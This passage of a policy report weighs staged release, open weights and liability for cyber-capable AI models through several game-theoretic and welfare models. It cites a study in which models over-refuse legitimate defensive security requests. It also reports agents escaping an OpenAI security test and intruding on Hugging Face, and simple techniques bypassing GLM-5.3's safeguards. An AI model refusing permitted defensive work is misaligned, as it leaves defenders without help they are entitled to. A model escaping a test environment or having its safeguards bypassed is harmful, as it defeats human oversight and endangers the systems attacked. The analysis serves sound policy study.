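4. Once the exploit is ready, the attacker can use it every week. Each use costs the defender one unit multiplied by the share of machines still unpatched. That share starts to fall when the patch ships, at an adoption rate of 11 percentage points a week.

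Landolt and colleagues solve this contest by backward induction. In the last week, the value of each possible situation is the damage done that week, since nothing follows. For the week before, they take each situation and each pair of actions, and add that week's damage to the average value of the situations that could follow. The result is a table in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and they use it to calculate each side's best choice, which may be to pick at random between actions. Repeating this back to the first week gives the expected damage under that release policy. Subtracting 0.05 for each action the defender takes gives "defender welfare", and subtracting another 0.05 for each week of delay gives the payoff that the developer maximises.

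A public release gives attackers and defenders the new model, and an embargo leaves both with the old one, so the capability gap is zero in either case. The average waiting times for one flaw show why this matters. They are calculated from the estimated success rates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and exclude the attacker's route through the patch.

| Release policy | Attacker uses | Defender uses | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
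|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Embargo | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defender-first window | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Only the defender-first window puts the patch ahead of the exploit on average, provided it stays open long enough.

### What the game finds

Welfare is always negative, because the defender can only lose. A value of −13 is roughly the damage from 13 weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw.

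If attacker and defender always have the same model, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Patches still take as long to install as before, so an attacker who is ready sooner has more weeks to attack unpatched machines.

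If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, welfare rises to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. The developer's best restricted-access window for this release is 24 weeks, which improves welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. If the −9.47 is for a gap that lasts all 48 weeks, as it appears to be, the 24-week window gives 93% of the welfare gain, and extending it to 48 weeks would add about 0.27 to welfare and 1.2 to the developer's loss from delay.

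Landolt and colleagues then repeat the calculation for a single flaw 150 times for each of four model releases, each time drawing success rates at random from the range of their estimates.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a defender-first window is best | Median best window | Average welfare gain over public release | Reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 4.06 | 41% |
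| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 2.94 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 1.31 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 2.17 | 23% |

The weakest result is for the two most similar models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues draw the old and new rates independently, so Opus 4.6 is slower at building exploits in about a third of draws. It isn't surprising, then, that a head start with Opus 4.6 is sometimes worth nothing.

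The draws behind these percentages vary only the success rates, not the cost of delay, the adoption rate or the structure of the game. The percentages are therefore not the probability that a defender-first window is the right policy in practice.

### How far to trust the numbers

Five personas, all run on one language model that was not among those rated, estimated the success rates. Landolt and colleagues say that these estimates determine how large the protective gap is, not whether it protects. This is a fair defence of the direction of the result, since a slower attacker can hardly leave the defender worse off in this game, but a weaker defence of the 80% to 95% figures. The personas probably share many of the underlying model's errors, so the spread of their answers probably understates how wrong they could be together.

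The length of the window is less certain, because no public data show what a week of delay costs a developer. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs, found those for which a window of intermediate length is best, and chose their value of 0.05 from among them. They acknowledge that the 24-week figure depends on this choice, and say that the model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

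The game also models at most three flaws, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of flaws. Going from one flaw to two doubles the best window from 12 weeks to 24. Early users of Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws, and the best window for that many can't be inferred from the game.

Two other simplifications push the estimate of harm in opposite directions. The attacker cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by attacking, which Landolt and colleagues say makes their estimate an upper bound. The defender can see the attacker's progress exactly, which no real defender can. They concede that this makes the defender more effective than it would be in practice, but argue that it does not change the choice of release policy because the protection comes from the capability gap.

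They have no comparable answer to the game's lack of substitute models. In the game, an attacker stays on the old model until the developer decides otherwise. In practice, Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually lag by about eight months, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have similar models in slightly less than a year if it doesn't already. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. A 24-week window would fit within both estimates, but a theft can end it at any time.

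### What the sensitivity screening shows

Landolt and colleagues used the Morris method to find which of the five success rates matter most. The rates for testing and writing patches had the largest effect on both attack success and defender welfare, which supports the idea that defenders need help fixing flaws as well as finding them. The rate for turning a patch into an exploit mattered least, because an attacker can usually build an exploit about as fast without the patch.

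The effect of each rate also varied with the starting point, by about as much as its average size. Landolt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the effects are "interaction-heavy". Some of the variation probably does come from interactions, but some could arise even if no rate influenced any other. The average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its success rate, so raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the wait by five weeks, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 shortens it by less than two days. A full factorial design would separate the two explanations.

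Such a test would still compare pairs of success rates, such as those for patch testing and exploit building. The screening didn't vary the release window or the adoption rate, so it cannot show whether access limits and defensive work reinforce each other.

In a separate test, Landolt and colleagues varied the adoption rate and measured how often attackers get their exploit from a shipped patch. When installation is slow, this happens up to 21% of the time with one flaw and 54% with two. The rate drops to zero once about 45% of machines install the patch each week, which means full coverage in a little over two weeks. Shipping patches sooner therefore gives attackers more to copy unless installation also speeds up.

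### Filling in the missing case

The game leaves out the case in which attackers have Mythos Preview and defenders still use Opus 4.6. The published success rates are enough to calculate this case for a single flaw, because neither side then has to divide its effort.

The next table does this, assuming that defenders ship each patch as soon as they have tested it, that attackers copy a shipped patch when that is quicker, and that attackers held at Opus 4.6 stay there. Damage is in the same units as in the game, but excludes the small penalties for actions and delay. The last row adds a defensive investment that is not in the game, which cuts installation time from nine weeks to three.

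| Defenders | Damage if attackers have Mythos Preview | Damage if attackers are held at Opus 4.6 | Damage prevented by holding them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, nine-week installation | 10.46 | 7.50 | 2.96 |
| Mythos Preview, nine-week installation | 7.66 | 5.18 | 2.48 |
| Mythos Preview, three-week installation | 4.98 | 3.08 | 1.90 |

In the table, damage is almost the same when both sides have the new model (7.66) as when neither does (7.50), which matches the main finding of Landolt and colleagues. The 2.48 in the second row is also close to their average gain of 2.17 for one flaw.

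But the measures overlap. An attack does damage in a given week only if the exploit is ready and some machines are still unpatched, so each measure leaves less damage for the other to prevent. Used separately, giving defenders the new model prevents 2.80 units of damage and holding attackers back prevents 2.96, a total of 5.76. Used together, they prevent 5.28, so the interaction is −0.48. Faster patch installation lowers the value of holding attackers back still further.

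This depends on the assumption that an exploit does new damage every week. Suppose instead that the attacker strikes only once, as soon as the exploit is ready, and that the damage is the share of machines unpatched at that moment. The same success rates then give a different pattern:

| Defenders | Damage if attackers have Mythos Preview | Damage if attackers are held at Opus 4.6 | Damage prevented by holding them back |
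|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, nine-week installation | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Mythos Preview, nine-week installation | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Mythos Preview, three-week installation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

When attackers strike only once, holding them back becomes more valuable as the defence improves, so the two measures are complements. Postponing the strike helps only if defenders patch machines in the meantime, and faster defenders patch more of them. If nobody patched anything, the strike would do the same damage later. This is a quantitative version of Toner's argument. The measures reinforce each other only up to a point, because defenders fast enough to patch nearly every machine before the strike would gain little from delaying it.

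Whether the measures reinforce each other therefore depends on whether postponing an attack counts as preventing harm. If spying or fraud continues for as long as the flaw stays open, each week of delay prevents a week of losses, even if nobody uses the time to repair anything. The date matters much less when the harm is a destroyed power station or an engineered epidemic. Toner is mainly concerned with this second kind of harm, for which the case for complements is sound as long as defenders start from behind.

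The interaction is modest either way. In these examples it amounts to 9% to 15% of what the two measures achieve together, so most of their combined value comes from their separate effects.

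## The case that access limits undercut defence

In the release game of Landolt and colleagues, attackers have only the old model until the developer releases the new one. People who think access limits undercut defence expect attackers to get an equivalent model sooner. A state agency or a criminal group can steal the new model, train a copy on its answers or download a rival developer's model, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait for permission. Restriction then delays ordinary defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. It also lowers the return on defensive investment, because a security team achieves less without the best tools.

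### Some reject restriction and some accept a short one

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), rejects limits on access to AI models. He argues that they at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. He wants policymakers to assume that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models, and to ask only whether defenders will have them too.

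The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, reaches the same conclusion by considering defenders' advantages. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers tend to avoid hosted models because the provider can monitor and block them, so Saxe expects limits on those models to affect mainly defenders. He would make hosted models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models, because he considers dependence on Chinese models a greater danger than misuse.

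Industry has made a similar case. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, said open models "broaden defensive capability". Some signatories earn money when customers run open models on their chips or in their data centres, so the letter is weak evidence by itself.

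In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept a short restriction but want most of the effort to go into resilience, the ability of systems to withstand attacks and recover from them. Like Toner, they expect attempts to keep a capability scarce to become increasingly invasive, because AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Governments would have to restrict open weights and eventually ordinary hosted access. One discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the controls, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in resilience in the meantime.

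Their main precedent is the internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the lasting response was to pay people for reporting flaws, improve browsers and operating systems, test software automatically and patch it faster. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders paid for much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

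They still say that limiting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run", and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They argue that if restriction gives defenders only a few extra months, the urgent task is to invest in defence during those months. This argument is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Claude Mythos Preview. It objects that continued restriction diverts money and political attention from patching and infrastructure. As evidence, it notes that the Trump administration tightened control over models while proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

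The proposed cut shows that defence was a low priority, but not that restriction was the reason. Kapoor and Narayanan offer another explanation, which is that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many organisations, while the executive can restrict a few companies by itself. If they are right, dropping the restrictions would free little money or effort for defence.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects to restriction only when users have no supervised alternative. Without one, he expects them to move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can audit what they do. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He proposes combining restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. The subsidy would make the restriction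 work better by keeping more of this activity in view. The survey shows that people evade rules, but not how many would stop if they had an approved service.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that offensive capability belongs to the whole system around a model, so restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient. They accept that restrictions gain time against particular attacks on particular products, but say that restrictions gain less against the general class of capability.

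### Refusals that stop defenders

A model may still refuse to help defenders who have access to it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer networks. It reports that models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral wording. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. Models refused more often when told that the user had permission, so a developer that wants to serve defenders has to verify them by some means other than their own word.

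In July 2026, access limits hindered defenders during a live attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an intrusion by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI security test, and needed to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. Its engineer Lewis Tunstall says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* that the leading commercial models blocked all of the team's requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own machines.

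Williamson concludes that governments should embrace open models and avoid rules that restrict defenders. Commey is more cautious, because nobody has compared the same investigation with and without refusals or measured how much time the refusals added. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house. Its experience also shows that a capable defender can find a substitute model quickly, though most hospitals would struggle to do so.

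In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle says she expects access limits to widen the gap between organisations that can defend themselves and those that can't. She argues that large companies and well-funded agencies can make up for a missing tool by hiring people, but small firms and public bodies can't, and much of the world's software depends on small teams of maintainers.

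### A model of who waits

These arguments depend on how long each group waits for a substitute model and what it does after getting one. Commey's welfare model gives both a number and compares four release policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it
- a defender-first window, followed by public release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
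- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

The model has three groups of actors. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute AI model if they cannot get the original, and they can strip the safeguards from open weights. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to obtain. Ordinary defenders are the many maintainers and organisations outside any early-access programme.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate, as in the head-start formula, so their waiting times are exponentially distributed. In the illustrative baseline, the rates are λ_S = 0.95 a year for attackers and λ_D = 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

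The capability gap at any moment is

gap = Δ₀ + q_S × (1 if attackers have the capability) − (q_D + ηn) × (1 if defenders have it).

Δ₀ is the gap before either side has the new capability, and q_S and q_D are the direct gains from having it. The reach n measures how widely defenders take part under a policy. It is 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 in a defender-first window and 1.00 with open weights. The productivity η is the extra protection from wide participation, which helps because different maintainers know different programs and settings. Safeguards on open weights reduce defenders' total gain by 13% and deter 62% of opportunistic misuse.

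Welfare adds up the broad benefits of a policy (b), such as privacy, competition and local control, and subtracts the harm from attackers (H) and a one-off cost for losses that cannot be undone (I):

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

H includes opportunistic misuse as well as the harm caused by the capability gap. Later effects are discounted at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so a permanent flow of one unit a year is worth 1/0.35 units, or about 2.86.

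### Access inversion

A group that obtains a capability at time T and keeps it has discounted access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. For an exponential wait with rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so the group's expected discounted access is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

Discounted access rises with λ. Under restriction, sophisticated attackers therefore have more discounted access than ordinary defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey calls this access inversion.

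In the baseline, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, whereas immediate release would give each side 2.86. Restriction therefore delays both sides, and defenders lose more access (0.95 years) than attackers do (0.77 years).

Even under access inversion, release can still help attackers more than defenders if the model is more useful for attack. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5. After one year, the chance of still lacking the capability is e^(−2), or 13.5%, for attackers and e^(−0.5), or 60.7%, for defenders. If the model gives each side one unit of capability, an immediate release adds 0.135 units to attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.607 to defenders'. If it gives attackers five units and defenders one, release adds 0.677 units for attackers, which is more than defenders gain even though attackers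 find substitutes four times as fast.

Opportunistic attackers hardly search for substitutes at all, so release gives them almost the full value of the model.

### The threshold for release

Commey first uses a simplified model, in which harm rises in proportion to the attackers' capability, to find the point at which broad release beats controlled access. Sophisticated attackers have the capability for a share λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) of discounted time under controlled access, and all of the time under broad release. No other part of the comparison depends on λ_S.

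Let θ be the welfare advantage that control would have if these attackers never found a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with permanent access. Broad release wins once λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) exceeds θ, which happens above the threshold

λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if attackers need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, release is better only if they need less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, control is better however quickly attackers find a substitute. If θ is zero or less, because the broad benefits are very large, release is better even if sophisticated attackers would never find one.

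### Results for the four policies

In the full model, the harm curve is nearly flat when defenders are far ahead and steep when attackers are far ahead. At the baseline, the defender-first window has the highest welfare, slightly higher than safeguarded open weights. The totals below are Commey's, and the parts are calculated from the same formulas and baseline values.

| Part of welfare | Defender-first window | Safeguarded open weights | Controlled access | Minimally restricted weights |
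|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad benefits | +0.752 | +0.971 | +0.229 | +1.143 |
| Harm from sophisticated attackers | −1.038 | −1.030 | −1.617 | −0.807 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.401 | −0.673 | −0.071 | −1.771 |
| Irreversible losses and cost of delay | −0.380 | −0.380 | 0 | −0.520 |
| **Total** | **−1.067** | **−1.112** | **−1.459** | **−1.955** |

The window in this result lasts 1.72 years. Commey does not recommend that length, which is close to the two-year maximum set in advance.

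Sophisticated attackers cause less harm under safeguarded open weights than under controlled access (1.030 units compared with 1.617), as critics of restriction would expect. But safeguarded open weights add 0.602 units of harm from opportunistic misuse, which slightly more than cancels the gain, and another 0.380 from irreversible losses. They score higher than controlled access overall only because of their assumed benefits for privacy, competition and other purposes. If every policy had the same broad benefits as controlled access, controlled access would rank first at −1.459, a two-year window second at about −1.57 and safeguarded open weights third at about −1.86.

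The threshold for release also depends heavily on the extra broad benefits. With these benefits included and the other baseline values unchanged, safeguarded open weights beat control if sophisticated attackers need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. Without them, the threshold falls to about seven weeks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag between these two figures. A lag in release dates is not the same as an attacker's wait, but if the wait is close to half a year, the choice between control and release depends largely on whether regulators count benefits unrelated to security.

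In Commey's sensitivity test of 2,048 input combinations, safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose, and nobody knows how likely each one is in reality, so these shares are not probabilities.

The share of combinations in which controlled access is best depends on the ranges used. It is 7.7% with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4%. Many results are close. In the main design, the window is best in 642 combinations, but by less than 0.01 units in 118 of them. The size of the broad benefits matters at least as much as attackers' speed. As those benefits rise from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%.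 As attackers get faster relative to defenders, it falls from 25.3% to 12.9%.

### Which defences lose value under restriction

Commey finds that fast substitution by attackers makes release the better policy only when wide participation also improves defence and defenders turn access into protection quickly. Safeguarded open weights are best in 26.8% of combinations when η is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 60.4% when it is in the highest quarter. In a separate test that adds a delay between the release of the weights and their effective use, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders have the model working before sophisticated attackers do.

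The next table uses the baseline values to test whether restriction lowers the return on two defensive investments. The first doubles η from 0.55 to 1.10, for example by giving small maintainers tools to check and ship AI-written patches. The second lowers Δ₀ by 0.5 through protection that does not need the new model, such as backups and separated networks. The figures count all harm and irreversible losses but leave out the broad benefits.

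| Defensive investment | Harm with safeguarded open weights | Harm with controlled access | Harm prevented by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.083 | 1.688 | 0.40 |
| Wide participation twice as productive | 1.606 | 1.599 | 0.01 |
| Protection that needs no new model | 1.590 | 1.023 | 0.57 |

Both investments prevent almost the same amount of harm if the weights are open (0.48 and 0.49). Under controlled access, better tools for small maintainers prevent only 0.09, because few of them take part and they wait 17 months on average for a substitute. The interaction between these tools and restriction is −0.39, so the two measures overlap almost completely. A regulator that had already paid for the tools would gain almost no security by adding restriction.

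Backups and separated networks have the opposite interaction, +0.17, because they prevent 0.67 when access is controlled. Restriction leaves some periods in which attackers have the capability and defenders don't, and general protection is worth most when the gap between them is large. Critics of restriction are therefore right about defensive work that depends on the restricted model, but their argument doesn't apply to resilience in general. Many of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and several of Toner's, don't require access to the newest model.

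The size of the overlap depends on the assumption that controlled access reaches few defenders. If it reached as many as the defender-first window does, the tools for small maintainers would prevent 0.19 instead of 0.09. That is well short of 0.48, partly because the defenders in this calculation still have to wait for a substitute.

### Opportunistic misuse

Baloo concedes that the best argument for restriction is about less skilled attackers. Elite state hackers already have advanced tools, but a capable model can pack years of expertise into a simple interface, so more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Access controls slow that spread even if they don't stop the most determined groups.

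There is evidence of misuse, but it does not show how much open weights help attackers. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Some of those hackers might have succeeded without it or with another model. Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for several years without transforming how attackers work.

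A stronger test began in August 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build complete cyberattacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing after about a month that little had changed, and that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and is not a cybersecurity expert. The wave does not settle the question, because reported flaws increase when either attackers or defenders search harder, and a few months is a short time to judge.

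Commey's ranking depends heavily on how well safeguards deter casual misuse. The baseline assumes they stop 62% of it. If they stopped less than about 42%, controlled access would beat safeguarded open weights even with all the broad benefits counted. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer. Their figure also doesn't measure how many casual users would try to get past the safeguards. With open weights, however, casual users can download a copy that someone else has stripped of its safeguards.

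### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that restricts a model for too long can still release it later, but it can't take back weights it released too early. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this puts heavy pressure on developers to get their checks right before release, especially since evaluations are better at signalling that a model may be dangerous than at showing it is safe.

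Commey represents this problem as a fixed cost of 0.38 units for safeguarded weights at the baseline. That cost covers expected losses from copies that stay in circulation, but the developer in Commey's model commits to a policy at the start and learns nothing afterwards. In practice, a few months of restricted use can reveal how dangerous an AI model is and how quickly rivals are catching up, and this information is useful only while the developer can still change its policy. Commey's model therefore probably understates the case for a short initial restriction.

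Attackers who already have a substitute can also steal data or destroy equipment while defenders wait for the original model, and releasing it later will not reverse those losses. Commey considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Restricting the original model does not weaken that state, and is justified only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss to outweigh the harm to defenders.

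Once a comparable model is available as open weights, opportunistic attackers can download that one, and withholding the original prevents much less misuse. The argument from irreversibility is strongest for the first model to reach a given level of capability, and it weakens as others catch up. How quickly they catch up can change. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their models, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. If other developers do the same, restricting a model will delay attackers for longer, because substitutes will take longer to appear.

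## The case that a head start pays only with the right incentives to use it

The arguments for and against access limits mostly take defenders' effort for granted. Commey gives selected defenders a fixed deployment rate. In the release game of Landolt and colleagues, the defender suffers all the damage from an exploit, so it always has a reason to work hard. Real defenders often bear only part of the harm. When criminals break into a bank, its customers and business partners may lose money too, but the bank alone pays for finding and repairing the flaws. On the third view, such a bank will waste part of a head start unless it loses something by doing so.

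### Combining a window with liability

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. A defensive window gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin. Liability, the share of the harm the bank has to pay for, determines how hard the bank works in that time.

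Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than holding it liable for all of it, even with a window. Higher liability makes the bank spend more on defence, but an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear soon hurries to find one first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents.

A longer window weakens this objection, because an attacker who is still shut out can't hurry. Gans therefore finds that longer preparation calls for "weakly higher" liability, meaning the same or more. In the main case he analyses, where the bank starts with little exposure, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

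But a longer window also makes everyone else wait longer for the model. If that delay is costly, a shorter window with partial liability may be better. Depending on the costs, the best combination of window and liability amounts to withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. Gans also finds that better search tools for both sides make staged access the best choice in more circumstances but do not necessarily lengthen the best window. More capable models are therefore not in themselves a reason for longer restrictions.

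These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough. Many real banks may be too exposed, since the industry runs on many decades-old systems that may be especially vulnerable, as DT Next's *AI model* points out.

### Why an attacker hurries

This report's own model, which is simpler than Gans's, shows how hurrying works. The bank's software has one flaw. The bank finds and repairs it at rate r, and the attacker finds it at rate a. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker gains V from the breach. If the bank finds it first, the attacker sees the repair and stops searching. Searching at rate a costs the attacker ca²/2 per year, so doubling the search rate quadruples the yearly cost.

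The attacker wins with probability a/(a + r), and the race lasts 1/(a + r) years on average. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(Va − ca²/2)/(a + r),

which is highest at

a = −r + √(r² + 2rV/c).

This search rate rises with r. An attacker with a slow rival can save money by searching slowly, but a faster rival makes slow searching riskier. If V/c is 2 and the bank's repair rate rises from 1 to 4 a year, the attacker's search rate rises from 1.24 to 1.66, and the chance of a breach falls from 0.553 to 0.293. It would have fallen to 0.236 if the attacker had not sped up, so the faster search cancels about a fifth of the reduction.

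Suppose the bank also gets a half-year window in which only it can search. The flaw survives the window with probability e^(−r/2), in which case the race begins as before.

| Chance of a breach | No window | Half-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Slow repair (r = 1) | 0.553 | 0.335 |
| Fast repair (r = 4) | 0.293 | 0.040 |

Faster repair alone prevents 0.260, the window alone prevents 0.218, and both together prevent 0.513. The interaction, calculated from unrounded values, is +0.036, so the measures are complements.

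The interaction is positive here because the attacker hurries. If the attacker always searched at a rate of 1.24, the interaction would be −0.013, a slight overlap. The window adds more when the attacker responds, because it gives the bank a period of fast repair that the attacker cannot counter by speeding up.

Faster repair does not always make attackers search harder, however. This model assumes that they stop paying as soon as the race ends. If an attacker instead has to pay for the whole search in advance, at a cost of ca, and V/c is again 2, faster repair makes the attacker search harder only up to a repair rate of 0.5 a year. Above that rate the attacker searches less, and gives up at 2 or more, so faster repair would prevent more breaches than a model with an unresponsive attacker predicts. The case for partial liability is therefore stronger against attackers who can stop and start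 at little cost than against those who must first build a team or buy equipment.

### When the bank chooses its own effort

In the last table the repair rate was fixed. To include liability, suppose that repairing at rate r costs the bank r²/2 units a year, that a breach does 8.83 units of harm, and that the bank pays for some share of this harm. The bank and the attacker each choose their best speed given the other's. The harm of 8.83 is chosen so that the repair rates match the earlier ones, with a bank that pays for 16% of the harm repairing at a rate of 1 and a bank that pays for all of it repairing at a rate of 4. "Total cost" in the next table is the expected harm plus the bank's spending.

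| Share of harm the bank pays | Chance of a breach, no window | Total cost, no window | Chance of a breach, half-year window | Total cost, half-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.553 | 5.104 | 0.354 | 3.426 |
| 50% | 0.384 | 4.143 | 0.148 | 2.171 |
| 88% | 0.309 | **3.991** | 0.084 | 2.001 |
| 95% | 0.299 | 3.994 | 0.077 | **1.999** |
| 100% | 0.293 | 4.000 | 0.073 | 2.000 |

Without a window, total cost is lowest when the bank pays for about 88% of the harm. A bank that pays for all of it spends too much on repairs, because it treats the attacker's speed as fixed and ignores that its own repairs make the attacker hurry. Raising its share from 88% to 100% makes it spend another 0.148 units to prevent 0.139 units of harm. With the window, the best share rises to about 95%. Both results are in the same direction as Gans's findings.

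However, full liability costs only 0.2% more than the best share without a window, and the difference is even smaller with one. A 16% share costs 28% more than the best share without a window and 71% more with one. In this example, a regulator who can't work out the best share should worry much more about setting liability too low than too high.

The window also works less well than it did with fixed repair rates. With full liability, the chance of a breach is 0.073 instead of 0.040, because the bank repairs more slowly while it is safe. It starts the window at a repair rate of 2 and reaches 4 only at the end, when the attacker is about to gain access. Liability and the window are still complements, because raising the bank's share from 16% to 100% saves 1.10 units without a window and 1.43 with one.

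If the bank pays for 16% of the harm, no head start, however short, is worthwhile once each year of delayed public access costs more than about 4.6 units. If the bank pays for all of the harm, a short head start is worthwhile until delay costs 8 units a year. Between those two figures, a head start is worthwhile only with the stronger incentive.

### Deadlines as an incentive

Deadlines, like liability, can make a defender use its time, and computer security has long relied on them. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study the protected period that a software maker gets to release a patch before a flaw becomes public. They start from the observation that this period indirectly affects both how quickly the maker produces a patch and how good the patch is.

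A limited period of secrecy gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so. If the flaw stayed secret indefinitely, the maker could postpone the repair and leave its customers to bear the risk. With a set publication date, a maker that has no patch ready by then faces angry customers and attackers who know about the flaw. But if the period is too short, the maker may have to choose between a poor patch and none.

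With a fixed level of liability, a longer window gives defenders more time but less urgency. In the example above, a fully liable bank starts a half-year window at half its final speed, but would start a one-year window at a third of it. The extra time still lowers the chance of a breach, from 0.073 to 0.033, but by less than it would if the bank worked at full speed throughout. A disclosure deadline creates urgency by being short. Gans's combination uses liability to create the urgency, so the window can be long.

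A defender-first window is also a weaker deadline than a disclosure date. A software maker that has received a report knows which flaw to fix, and everyone can see whether it has done so. When early access to an AI model ends, nobody publishes a list of the flaws defenders should have found, so a bank that barely searched looks the same as one that searched hard, at least until someone attacks it. Early-access programmes could create more pressure by requiring participants to report what they found and how long each repair took.

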